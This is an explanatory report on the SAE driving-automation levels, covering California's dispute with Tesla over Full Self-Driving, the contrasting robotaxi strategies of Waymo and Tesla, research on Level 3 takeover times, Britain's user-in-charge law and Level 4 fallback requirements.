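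J3016 does not permit this, since a Level 4 system under test remains Level 4 whoever supervises it. But even careful readers get this wrong, as when Stayton and Stilgoe wrote that, by SAE's definition, test cars that need a backup driver could be no higher than Level 3. Commenting in January 2022 on a Pennsylvania bill that would have applied from Level 3 up, Koopman proposed closing the gap by extending the bill to any pre-production feature that controls steering and needs a test driver. He also described an abuse in the other direction, in which a company declares its robotaxi to be Level 3 and makes the passenger responsible for pressing a panic button, in terms that few riders would read.

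Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software made California the main test of the rule. Tesla released trial versions to selected customers and told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the software was Level 2. In December 2021 Lena Gonzalez, chair of the state Senate's transportation committee, sent the DMV a letter headed *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Beta Testing*, asking for its assessment. She had seen videos in which only the driver's quick action seemed to prevent a collision, though she could not vouch for them.

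The same month, Smith (2021) argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* that Tesla was breaking state law. He distinguished two levels that the phrase "design intent" can conflate. The functional level is what the developer assumes the system can do now, and the aspirational level is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. In his view, FSD was functionally a driver assistance feature and aspirationally an automated driving system. His evidence for the aspiration came from Tesla. He took the product's name as a sign of the goal and the word "beta" as a sign of the stage of development. Tesla's chief executive had said that the company needed a public beta because it could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. Customers were told to watch constantly because the software might do the wrong thing at the worst time. California's law allowed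 test drivers to be people designated by the manufacturer, and Smith thought these customers qualified.

Tesla's position had some support. Smith agreed that the software needed an attentive driver and that people used these cars mainly to get somewhere. In 2016 he had relied on that point to distinguish Autopilot from Uber's test cars. The edition of J3016 that California's regulations cited at the time also lacked SAE's statement that supervised testing does not turn an automated system into driver assistance.

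In January 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reviewing the matter, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The review mattered because a company under the testing rules had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, and the state published those reports along with data on how often the self-driving systems disengaged. Tesla demonstrated the software to the department that year and objected to two of the department's outside consultants, Smith and the Berkeley engineer Steven Shladover, alleging bias, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV*.

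The state's next decision against Tesla, in December 2025, concerned its advertising. The department adopted a judge's finding that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It softened the planned penalty, a 30-day suspension of Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences, and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot". Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the other name. The decision rested on the fact that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still could not. This seems to conflict with the idea that Tesla was testing an autonomous vehicle, though Smith's two levels allow both to be true.

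The department then changed the rule. Regulations it announced in April 2026 cover a vehicle that is "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5, according to California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. Having a person monitor a test vehicle does not change its status. The department may also use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle is covered, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other regulators and the media. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department added those examples during the consultation to make clear to companies what it might rely on. The regulations now cite the 2021 edition of J3016.

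The dispute ended with a different rule, but the classification did not change, and TechSpot still described FSD as a Level 2 system in August 2026. A second state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, had taken the same view of Tesla's ride service in California. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that the person behind the wheel is legally the driver, and that the service has no autonomous-vehicle reporting duties because the system is Level 2. On some of its "Robotaxi" rides the driver never engages the software, according to Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025).

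The episode supports a narrower criticism than Koopman's original one. J3016 is clear about a prototype with a test driver. It is much less clear about software that a company sells as driver assistance but plans to turn into something more through updates, because "design intent" could refer to the current release or to the planned product. California's new wording leans towards the second reading and lets officials look for the intent themselves. This creates some uncertainty for any carmaker that sells a genuine Level 2 assistant and also plans a Level 3 system.

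### Whether people understand the levels

Most of these criticisms assume that the levels confuse people and that better terms would confuse them less. Researchers at the MIT AgeLab tested the second assumption in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* by comparing their own set of terms with J3016's, and found that the new terms had a mixed benefit. Under both sets, consumers were best at telling the extremes apart, and the researchers wondered whether a simpler scheme would serve them better. They proposed two words for the public, "driving" and "riding", at least until somebody develops and tests a way of teaching the rest.

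This is awkward for both J3016 and its rivals. Koopman's four modes and Mobileye's terms also have middle categories, and the MIT result gives no reason to think buyers would find those easier. The pair of terms the researchers recommend is close to the division in SAE's own chart between "you are driving" and "you are not driving". A Level 3 user fits neither term well, because this person rides until the alert and then has to drive.

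Other evidence of confusion is more indirect. Canellas and Haga cite a 2018 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, of 1,212 owners of vehicles with driver assistance. Many were willing to do other things, look away from the road or rely on the technology instead of ordinary safe driving, which the foundation thought might show a lack of understanding. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a trade-press interviewer told Wendling that advanced driver-assistance systems and automated driving systems "represent the same thing", although J3016 makes its clearest distinction between them. Wendling thought that the simplified public chart did a good job and said that SAE had received few complaints about it. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that people understand the chart, because those who misunderstand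 it rarely know that they should complain.

Misunderstanding and misuse also need to be measured separately. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old Sacramento man whose Tesla hit a police car told the authorities he had fallen asleep while it was in self-driving mode. He may have believed the car could drive without him, or he may just have been tired. He may never have heard of the SAE levels. Owners who look away from the road could know the rule against it and break it because nothing bad has happened so far.

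A useful experiment would give buyers the same car with a randomly assigned description: the SAE level, Koopman's mode, Mobileye's terms, or just "driving". Researchers would first ask the buyers who has to watch the road and what happens if the driver ignores an alert, then record how long they look away from the road and how quickly they take over. A scheme that improved buyers' answers but not their driving would hardly justify rewriting the laws that now cite J3016.

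Tesla has unintentionally started a cruder version of this test. It renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Records of how attentive the same European drivers were before and after the name changed in October 2026 would be informative, provided that the software did not change at the same time. Comparing European drivers with American ones would prove little, because their roads and rules differ. If such a blunt name made no difference to how the Europeans drove, a new set of level names probably would not either.

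## Starting in a small domain or aiming at every road

Because a feature's level and its domain are separate, a company that wants to give its driving system more authority can raise the level first or widen the domain first. Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu removed the human early and ran their cars at Level 4, but only in small areas they had mapped in detail, which they have been enlarging since. Tesla began with a wide domain. Its customers can use Full Self-Driving on almost any road as long as they supervise it, and Tesla plans to end the supervision when the software is good enough. Some other developers of end-to-end driving take the same route. In an end-to-end system, a neural network trained on recordings of driving turns camera images into steering and speed, without separate hand-written stages for recognising objects and planning a path.

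### Removing the human first

Waymo's strategy came partly from a failed attempt at supervised driving. In the early 2010s Google, whose car project later became Waymo, let employees try a motorway driving feature that required them to stay alert. Video from the cars showed some employees using their phones and napping. Google gave up on the feature and set out to build a car that needed no driver.

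A car with no driver has to be its own fallback from the first trip, so the developer must solve the hardest problem, what the car does when something goes wrong, before the car carries any passengers. But the developer has to solve it only for a limited set of streets, and can leave out snow or motorways until the system can handle them. Maps also reduce the work. Waymo makes its maps with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so the car can compare what its sensors detect with a stored record of the road.

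The other advantage of starting in a small domain is that the evidence is easier to interpret. When driverless taxis complete a million miles in a district, they use the same software, streets and fallback as the next passenger's ride will. Nobody has to work out how much of a good record was due to an alert human driver.

The usual objection to starting in a small domain is that it is slow and expensive, because the company has to map, test and staff every new place. It was slow at first. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles, most of them with a test driver on board. The next 10 million took one year, and by August 2026 the total had passed 200 million. In late October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly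 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Expansion is no longer slow, but it may still be expensive, since a company with enough money can expand quickly at a high cost per city.

### Removing the human last

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued the opposite to investors in October 2025, saying that a software update could make millions of cars Tesla had already sold driverless. According to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), customers had by then driven 6 billion miles with the software under supervision.

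The argument for so much data is strongest for rare events. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would have come up about 600 times in 6 billion miles, but only about 20 times in Waymo's 200 million. If the cars record these encounters, engineers can train the network on them, and the human driver's reaction often shows what the car should have done. The miles also come from many kinds of road, so the network should learn to drive in general, not just around Phoenix.

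Expanding to a new place should then cost little, because customers already drive there in cars they paid for. In Europe, the supervised software reached nine countries in about half a year, which no company has done with driverless taxis. Dutch regulators approved it in April 2026, and by the autumn more than 100,000 users in those nine EU countries had driven over 160 million kilometres with it, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*.

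The weak point has been the last step, removing human supervision. In July 2025 Musk forecast that Tesla's driverless taxis would probably reach around half of all Americans by the end of the year (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision*, 2026), but they fell far short. Customers' own cars still need a driver who watches. In October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors that unsupervised driving would reach those cars "somewhere around Q2 next year", with version 15 of the software (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026).

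Tesla acknowledged on a call that cars with its older computer, Hardware 3, cannot support unsupervised driving, so the single software update Musk promised cannot reach part of the fleet that was supposed to receive it. On the same call, Tesla skipped a shareholder's question about free upgrades. Owners of these cars get a reduced version of the newer software, which engineers made by training a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

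### Staying supervised

A carmaker can also keep the human driver, at least for now. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes an industry moving away from an all-or-nothing race to the higher levels. Carmakers are concentrating on what they call Level 2+, systems that perform much like Level 3 but leave the driver responsible, and are using them to build revenue, data and a basis for later regulation.

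Supervised driving systems are selling well. 苏 reports that Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, and that more than three quarters of its new cars in North America came with one. The count includes customers who bought the software outright. Tesla says the software is also increasing demand in the markets where it is available. Mercedes-Benz made a similar judgment when it dropped its Level 3 option and offered a Level 2 system with a far wider domain.

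Staying at Level 2 is also legally easier for a carmaker. The person in the seat is the driver, so a claim after a crash usually starts with that person, and the company avoids the duties that many laws attach to Level 3 and above. The company can still be liable. Canellas and Haga argue that designers should foresee such crashes, and their argument gets stronger as the software improves, because drivers pay less attention to a system that rarely needs them. Carmakers that stay at Level 2 accept this inattention, which led Google to abandon its motorway feature.

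This may not be a separate strategy for some companies. A carmaker that sells Level 2 systems and collects data from them is doing what Tesla does, but without announcing a date for removing the driver.

### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's taxi service has followed Waymo's path much more closely than the one Musk described. It opened in June 2025 in a small part of Austin, Texas, with ten to twelve supervised cars. Rides with no safety operator on board began there in early 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) give the dates of the next launches, and Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists the cities in service in November.

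| Area | Driverless rides began | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Early 2026 | No driver |
| Dallas, Houston | April 2026 | No driver |
| Miami, Orlando, Tampa | July 2026 | No driver |
| Fort Worth, San Antonio | By November 2026 | No driver |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Not yet | A driver supervises |
| Phoenix, Las Vegas | Not yet | Tesla was preparing to launch in July |

All the cities where Tesla runs driverless cars are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer regulatory obstacles than other states, and Tesla keeps the cars inside a geofence in each city. The cars are Model Ys, but the fleets in Austin and Dallas also include the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla plans to introduce the Cybercab in Miami on 10 December.

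Austin has the largest published growth. Its geofence covered about 272 square miles earlier in 2026, 443 in November and 689 in early December, when Tesla extended it north to Round Rock. These areas overstate the service. IT之家 reports that enthusiasts have found parts of the Austin area where they cannot book a ride. In Houston, the creator of the independent site Robotaxi Tracker said that the map included downtown spots the cars would not serve, as Lambert reported in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (2026). The app quoted 40 minutes for a trip of two blocks. Tesla had 34 cars for the whole area, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026). A published geofence is therefore poor evidence of a system's operational design domain. It marks the outer limit of what the company offers, and the real service may be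 much smaller because of how many cars there are and where they will go.

Mileage is a better measure, but Tesla's figures are hard to interpret. The company announced 1 million unsupervised miles on 3 September 2026 (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026) and had nearly 2 million by the end of that month. On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, without making clear whether the total included supervised ones. The 8 million or so miles added since September could all be driverless. IT之家 puts the fleet's recent pace at about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times the mid-October rate, and growth of that kind would bring the total to roughly 10 million. But that pace covers every city, so it may include the Californian cars with drivers. In late October Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationwide, although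 Tesla had overtaken it in Austin for one week (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026).

### Where the strategies have converged

Tesla now does much of the local work that its strategy was supposed to make unnecessary. Before opening in a new metropolitan area, it tests there, obtains permits and trains the emergency services. Musk gave a reason for this caution on the July 2026 results call. "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news", he said, adding that regulators would immediately clamp down (transcript published by AllMind). A company that believes this has good reason to start with a few cars on streets it has tested, even if it trusts its software.

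The two approaches have differed most sharply over maps. Musk argued for years that cars relying on maps are brittle, presumably because a stored map is wrong as soon as a road crew moves a lane. In October 2026, after a shareholder complained about speed limits, parking and routes, Elluswamy said that Tesla was building its own maps from what its fleet learns. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*, concludes that Tesla's cars, like Waymo's, now record what the system cannot reliably work out for itself.

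This goes a little too far. Choosing a route is outside the dynamic driving task, so using a better route map is not a concession about the driving. Speed limits are part of that task, and Tesla has accepted that cameras alone are not good enough for determining them. But low cost per place was a large part of Tesla's argument, and a map that customers' cars update as they drive costs far less to extend than a lidar survey. The two companies could therefore both depend on maps and still have very different costs.

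### Whether supervised miles predict unsupervised safety

A crash rate under supervision measures the driver and the software together. If the software makes *e* errors per mile that would each cause a crash if left uncorrected, and the driver corrects a share *c* of them, the crash rate is *e* × (1 − *c*) per mile.

If a system's software makes an error that would cause a crash once every 50,000 miles, and supervising drivers catch 99 of every 100 such errors, the fleet has one of these crashes every 5 million miles. A system that makes a tenth as many errors, but whose less attentive drivers catch only 90 of every 100, has the same crash rate. Without drivers, the first system would crash once every 50,000 miles and the second once every 500,000. Crash counts from supervised driving therefore cannot distinguish the two systems, however many miles the fleets drive.

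Tesla's defenders can answer that the company has data on much more than crashes. It can examine each moment when a driver took over and simulate what the car would have done had the driver not intervened, which gives an estimate of *e*. This is a reasonable method, and Waymo also relied on test drivers before it removed them. But the estimate depends on the simulation and on how drivers behave. Some take over out of nervousness when the car would have coped. Others switch the feature off before a difficult junction, so the data omit any error the car would have made there. Trained test drivers following a protocol give cleaner data than customers do.

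Supervised miles also give almost no evidence about the fallback. When something fails, the driver takes over before anyone can learn whether the car could have reached a minimal risk condition by itself. Tesla has to collect that evidence in the driverless fleet, where it has far fewer miles. Ten million miles without a death would show, at 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, while the rate on American roads is a little over one. Minor crashes are much more common, so the same mileage can provide more evidence about them.

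### Whether skill carries over to new places

Tesla's supervised software works in many countries, which shows that a single network can handle a wide variety of roads well enough for a driver to find it useful. This is weaker evidence that the software could operate without a driver. A wide domain has always been easier at Level 2 because the driver deals with the system's mistakes. The error rate might double at an unfamiliar tram crossing without a supervising driver noticing much.

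Tesla enlarges its geofences one suburb at a time, which could mean that its system lacks general driving skill, but a boundary can have several causes. Regulation cannot explain most of the steps in Austin, because the city was in the same state throughout. The supply of cars could explain them, as Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs working there by October and only 34 cars of any kind in Houston. Tesla may also have wanted to test each new area before it removed the human driver there, which would be a sign that it does not yet trust the system's skill to carry over.

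Tesla began driverless rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in the same month, using Model Ys. If it published crashes, stoppages and calls for remote assistance per mile in each city, others could compare the first months there with the same period in Austin. Similar rates would support Tesla's view that a new city needs little new learning, and much higher rates in Florida would support Waymo's practice of proving the system in each place.

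## Level 3: a person as the fallback

At Level 3, a person stays in the driver's seat and may look away from the road, but must take over when the system asks. This differs from Tesla's system, whose users have to keep watching the road, and from Waymo's, which has no driver in the car. The arguments for and against Level 3 depend mostly on the few seconds after the request, when the system is still driving and the person is not yet ready to take over.

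### A handover step by step

A handover begins when a fault occurs or the car is about to leave the domain. SAE International gives the example of a failed radar sensor, which leaves the system unable to reliably detect objects in the car's path. The system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down, so that the person can take over in an orderly way. J3016 specifies only "at least several seconds", but the request has to come early enough for the person to respond appropriately.

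The person then becomes the driver and decides whether to carry on or stop somewhere safe. People can also take over without a request, and a Level 3 system must disengage when they do, because they may have felt a fault that it does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system may briefly delay disengaging, for instance until the car is out of a tight curve.

If the person does nothing, the system disengages "an appropriate time" after the request, and a failure mitigation strategy may then stop the car in its lane. SAE's example is a traffic-jam feature whose user fails to respond after the jam has cleared. Stopping then is awkward because the traffic behind is speeding up. A car without such a strategy could still be Level 3, because these stops are outside SAE's taxonomy.

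### How far the car travels

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, shows in his slides that a car covers 167 m at 60 km/h and 333 m at 120 km/h during a ten-second handover. The international rules for lane-keeping systems also use ten seconds as the notice period. The table gives the distance covered at constant speed for three lengths of notice, and its middle row uses the top speed of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot.

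| Speed | 5 seconds | 7 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 83 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 95 km/h | 132 m | 185 m | 264 m |
| 130 km/h | 181 m | 253 m | 361 m |

If the reason for the handover is an obstacle, the system has to recognise it early enough for the person to take over. At 130 km/h, a car that held its speed would need to identify a stopped lorry 361 m ahead to give ten seconds' notice. A car that started braking at a moderate 3 m/s² when it issued the request would stop in 12 seconds and about 217 m. Braking therefore gives the person more time and reduces the range the sensors need, but it puts a slow car in a fast lane.

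A system can easily give long notice when it can predict that it will leave its operational design domain. A map shows where the motorway ends, so the system can ask the person to take over a kilometre early. Handovers are harder when the system cannot predict the cause, such as a sudden fault or debris hidden by the vehicle in front.

### Receptivity and monitoring

SAE illustrates the user's receptivity with a fire alarm as well as a telephone. People in a building notice the alarm when it rings, even if none of them was monitoring it. The user does not have to notice every fault. If the glass falls out of a side mirror, for example, it does not affect the system's driving, and SAE does not expect the user to see it.

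Comparing a request to intervene to a fire alarm works well for noticing the request, but less well for what the person has to do next. Someone who hears a fire alarm leaves by a known route, and the fire brigade deals with the fire. After a request to intervene, the person has only seconds to find out what the system could not handle, locate the surrounding traffic and deal with the problem themselves. A person can be receptive in SAE's sense and still do this badly.

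SAE notes that monitoring the user, for example to detect over-reliance, is mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, but the definition of Level 3 does not require it. Without monitoring, the system cannot detect whether the user is receptive to a request to take over until it issues one.

### What the takeover experiments found

Most experiments on handovers have the same design. A volunteer sits in a driving simulator, often distracted by a film or a phone, while the automation drives. The system then requests a takeover a fixed time before a hazard (the time budget), and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to respond (the takeover time).

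*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In an early experiment from 2013, Gold and colleagues gave drivers at 120 km/h either five or seven seconds to take over. The drivers took 2.1 seconds on average when given five seconds and 2.9 when given seven. In 2015 Melcher and colleagues allowed ten seconds at 100 km/h, and takeover times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds.

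The largest synthesis is a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Comparing conditions within the same study, Zhang and colleagues found these differences:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
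|---|---|
| Longer time budget rather than a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert | +1.19 s (few studies) |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 s (few studies) |

In the first row, drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues think that drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors and adjust their position, so a quick takeover may be a sign of an emergency rather than a good handover. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where takeovers can be urgent.

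The mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds is well under a ten-second budget, but Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what budget is safe. Crashes come from the slowest people, and the averages leave out anyone who did not respond at all. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. The review by Liang and colleagues includes 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably test drivers who were watching the road, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly a customer absorbed in a film would respond.

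Newer experiments have kept the time budgets short. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (2025), drivers on a test rig had four or five seconds to respond in emergency takeovers at 60, 80 and 100 km/h. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), drivers who might be reading a text on a side screen had eight seconds. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, volunteers did a memory task while the simulator drove at 100 km/h, and the takeover request came seven seconds, or about 194 m, before a collision site. Each volunteer did nine takeovers after a ten-minute practice drive, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started.

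These experiments are efficient, but they probably make people look more ready than customers would be. A volunteer on the ninth takeover of the afternoon expects another, while someone who uses a Level 3 feature on the way to work may go weeks without an urgent request and may have been reading for half an hour when it comes. The one-second advantage on the second attempt suggests this difference matters.

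Liang and colleagues also estimate how much time people need. They define the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer, which is the time left to carry out the manoeuvre. From ten studies they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a budget of nearly nine seconds. The true requirement could be higher, because in eight of the eleven studies they list, the researchers recommended a time at least as long as the longest they had tried. However, Wan and Wu tried budgets of up to 60 seconds in 2018 and settled on ten. Drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm, so Liang and colleagues would have the car predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the notice to it.

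### Touching the wheel and understanding the traffic

The experiments measure takeover time in different ways. Some stop timing when the driver first touches the wheel or presses a button, as in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, a 2026 study that gave drivers five seconds' notice. Others stop at the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes between situations and seems to be largely reflex.

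Neither measure shows whether the driver knows what is in the next lane. Gold and colleagues found that drivers given a seven-second budget had low awareness of the situation, although they responded in under three seconds on average. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any density. Drivers seem to need the extra time to look at the cars around them.

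Researchers have begun to measure awareness separately. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested drivers' takeovers in nine combinations of traffic density and side task. It used questionnaires and eye movements to estimate each driver's awareness and spare mental capacity, and also recorded reaction time and takeover quality.

The clearest evidence that a driver can take over quickly and still drive badly comes from people woken from sleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) had 24 volunteers who were short of sleep nap for up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes in a simulator with a reclining seat. The system woke them with a takeover request and gave them 30 seconds to respond. Volunteers woken from the deeper stages of sleep did not take significantly longer to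 respond than those who were already awake, but they made more driving errors afterwards. Their heart rates rose while their brain activity still resembled sleep, which Tomzig and colleagues tentatively attribute to stress. The researchers recommend that nobody have to take over immediately after being woken from deep sleep.

At 130 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in thirty seconds. Some of the volunteers did not drive well even with that much time to take over, on a straight rural road with no traffic. A Level 3 user who dozes off and has ten seconds to take over on a busy motorway is therefore unlikely to drive well.

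### Inagaki and Sheridan's criticism

Inagaki asks on one of his slides, "What happens if the driver failed to react to the RTI?" (the request to intervene). He and Thomas Sheridan, who originated levels of automation, addressed this question in a critique of the 2016 edition of J3016. They argued that its definition of Level 3 was incomplete because it assumed a receptive person and left open what the system should do without one.

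Their argument compares two designs. In the first, the system asks the person to take over within a set time and switches off when the time runs out, whether or not anyone is driving. In the second, the system switches off only once it has confirmed that the person is driving, and otherwise does what it can to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Let *p* be the probability that the person takes over in time, *a* the benefit when that happens, *b* the benefit when the system handles the fallback, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody is driving. The expected values are:

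- first design: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- second design: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The second design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever the system's attempt is better than an uncontrolled car. Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a design in which people can refuse a request to take over if they feel unable to. It falls between the other two, since the system helps those who refuse but not those who fail to answer.

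They propose two amendments. SAE could restore a category from the 2014 edition of its standard and place it between Levels 3 and 4. In that category, the system asks a person to take over but can reach a minimal risk condition if the person does not. Or SAE could rewrite Level 3 so that the system keeps control when nobody responds. They conclude that without one of these changes, Level 3 is not a sound target for engineers.

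The calculation assumes that *p* is the same in both designs. Drivers who know that the car will stop by itself may respond less often, and if the system's fallback is worse than a person's, some of the gain disappears. Only a large change in behaviour would reverse the result, though, because a car with nobody driving is so dangerous.

SAE answers in the 2021 text that a Level 3 system may perform the fallback itself where it can, with a failure mitigation strategy for the remaining cases if the manufacturer provides one. J3016 therefore allows both the design that Inagaki and Sheridan want and the one they criticise, and a buyer cannot tell from the label "Level 3" which of them the car has.

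There is also a limit to how far SAE could go before Level 3 became Level 4, as the blog Safe Autonomy (2021) points out. Inagaki and Sheridan reply in effect that their category differs from Level 4 because its user still has to be receptive and the system does only what it can. That difference is real, but a regulator can deal with it without a new level by requiring every Level 3 car to cope with a person who does not respond.

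### Who is responsible: the British user-in-charge

J3016 assigns roles according to how a feature is designed, so a person who falls asleep in the driver's seat while a Level 3 feature is engaged is still the fallback-ready user. National law determines whether the sleeper has committed an offence.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a similar role, the "user-in-charge", for someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so, while an authorised feature is engaged. The role is wider than J3016's because it could include a person at the wheel of a car that can perform its own fallback. SAE would call that person a passenger. The law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each authorised vehicle must also have a company responsible for how it drives.

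*Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a part of the Act, gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. If the car jumps a red light, for example, the user-in-charge has not committed an offence. The immunity also covers the after-effects of something the car did before handing over control, provided the user-in-charge then drives as a careful and competent driver would.

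For most other purposes the user-in-charge counts as the driver. The immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, unpaid tolls, or anyone who tampers with the car to engage the feature outside its authorised conditions. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) lists roadworthiness, maintenance and resuming control on request among the duties that remain. Using a car in an obviously dangerous state can bring two years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result.

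The Act calls the request to take over a "transition demand" and the time allowed for it the "transition period". Ministers must set requirements to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that anyone who might legally be in charge, including disabled users, can perceive the demand, and that the period is long enough to prepare and take control. The car has to keep driving safely and legally throughout the period, give a further alert at the end, and respond safely if the person still has not taken over. This is close to what Inagaki and Sheridan asked for.

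A user-in-charge who sleeps through the demand therefore keeps the immunity until the transition period ends and then loses it, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of a response. People who rely on the immunity must normally prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not run out, so in practice they would need the car's records. A person who moves to the back seat still counts as the driver until someone else takes charge or the feature disengages.

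British drivers could not use these provisions straight away. The definition of the user-in-charge was not in force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* received Royal Assent. In late 2025 the government was still seeking views on transition demands in a call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. The most important detail is the length of the transition period. The takeover research supports a rough range for it but does not establish a safe value.

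### What would show that handovers are safe enough

The risk from handovers is the number of requests, multiplied by the share that people fail to handle and by the chance that a failure ends in a crash. Suppose a system issues a request every 100 km and one person in 1,000 does not respond in time. Over 100 million km there would be a million requests and 1,000 cars with nobody ready to drive. If one in 100 of those cars had a serious crash, handovers would cause ten serious crashes. If every car could reach the hard shoulder by itself, the number might be close to zero.

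Simulator averages supply none of these three quantities. The share of requests that fail is the easiest to get from cars in use. About 3,000 requests without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 fail, and a modest fleet could produce that many in a short time. But the requests would have to come from customers in ordinary use, and the manufacturer would have to count drivers who never responded. It would also have to report planned exits separately from sudden faults, since thousands of easy handovers at the end of traffic jams could hide a poor record in emergencies.

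Drivers can respond in time but poorly, as the sleepers in Tomzig and colleagues' simulator study showed. The records should therefore cover the first minute or so after each takeover, including any hard braking, swerves and collisions, and researchers should compare them with records of the same people driving manually on the same roads. Researchers should also count stops in lane separately, along with any rear-end crashes that follow.

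Mercedes-Benz is unlikely to provide much of this data now that the new S-Class no longer offers Drive Pilot. The Level 3 cars that Chinese regulators have begun to approve may be a better source if their makers publish the figures. Level 3 could be worthwhile even if handovers are less safe than ordinary driving, because the system might drive better than a person between handovers. A manufacturer that relies on this argument would need to publish crash rates for the whole time the feature is engaged, and count the crashes that happen just after the person takes over.

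## Level 4: the system as its own fallback

A Level 3 handover fails when nobody is ready to take over. A Level 4 system removes that risk by not relying on a person, but it must then handle its own faults and the end of its domain. In either case the car usually stops on a public road, so where it stops and for how long matter a great deal.

### Three functions and the hardware behind them

SAE International treats driving, performing the fallback and reaching a minimal risk condition as three separate functions, and a system that drives well may still be unable to do the other two. The fallback begins when the system can no longer drive normally, and at Level 4 it ends once the car is in a minimal risk condition.

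The fallback has to work after something has already broken, so the car must carry equipment that survives the fault. SAE gives these examples for Level 4:

| What fails | What the car still has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main electrical supply | A backup power source | Minimal risk condition |
| One computing module | A redundant module | Minimal risk condition |
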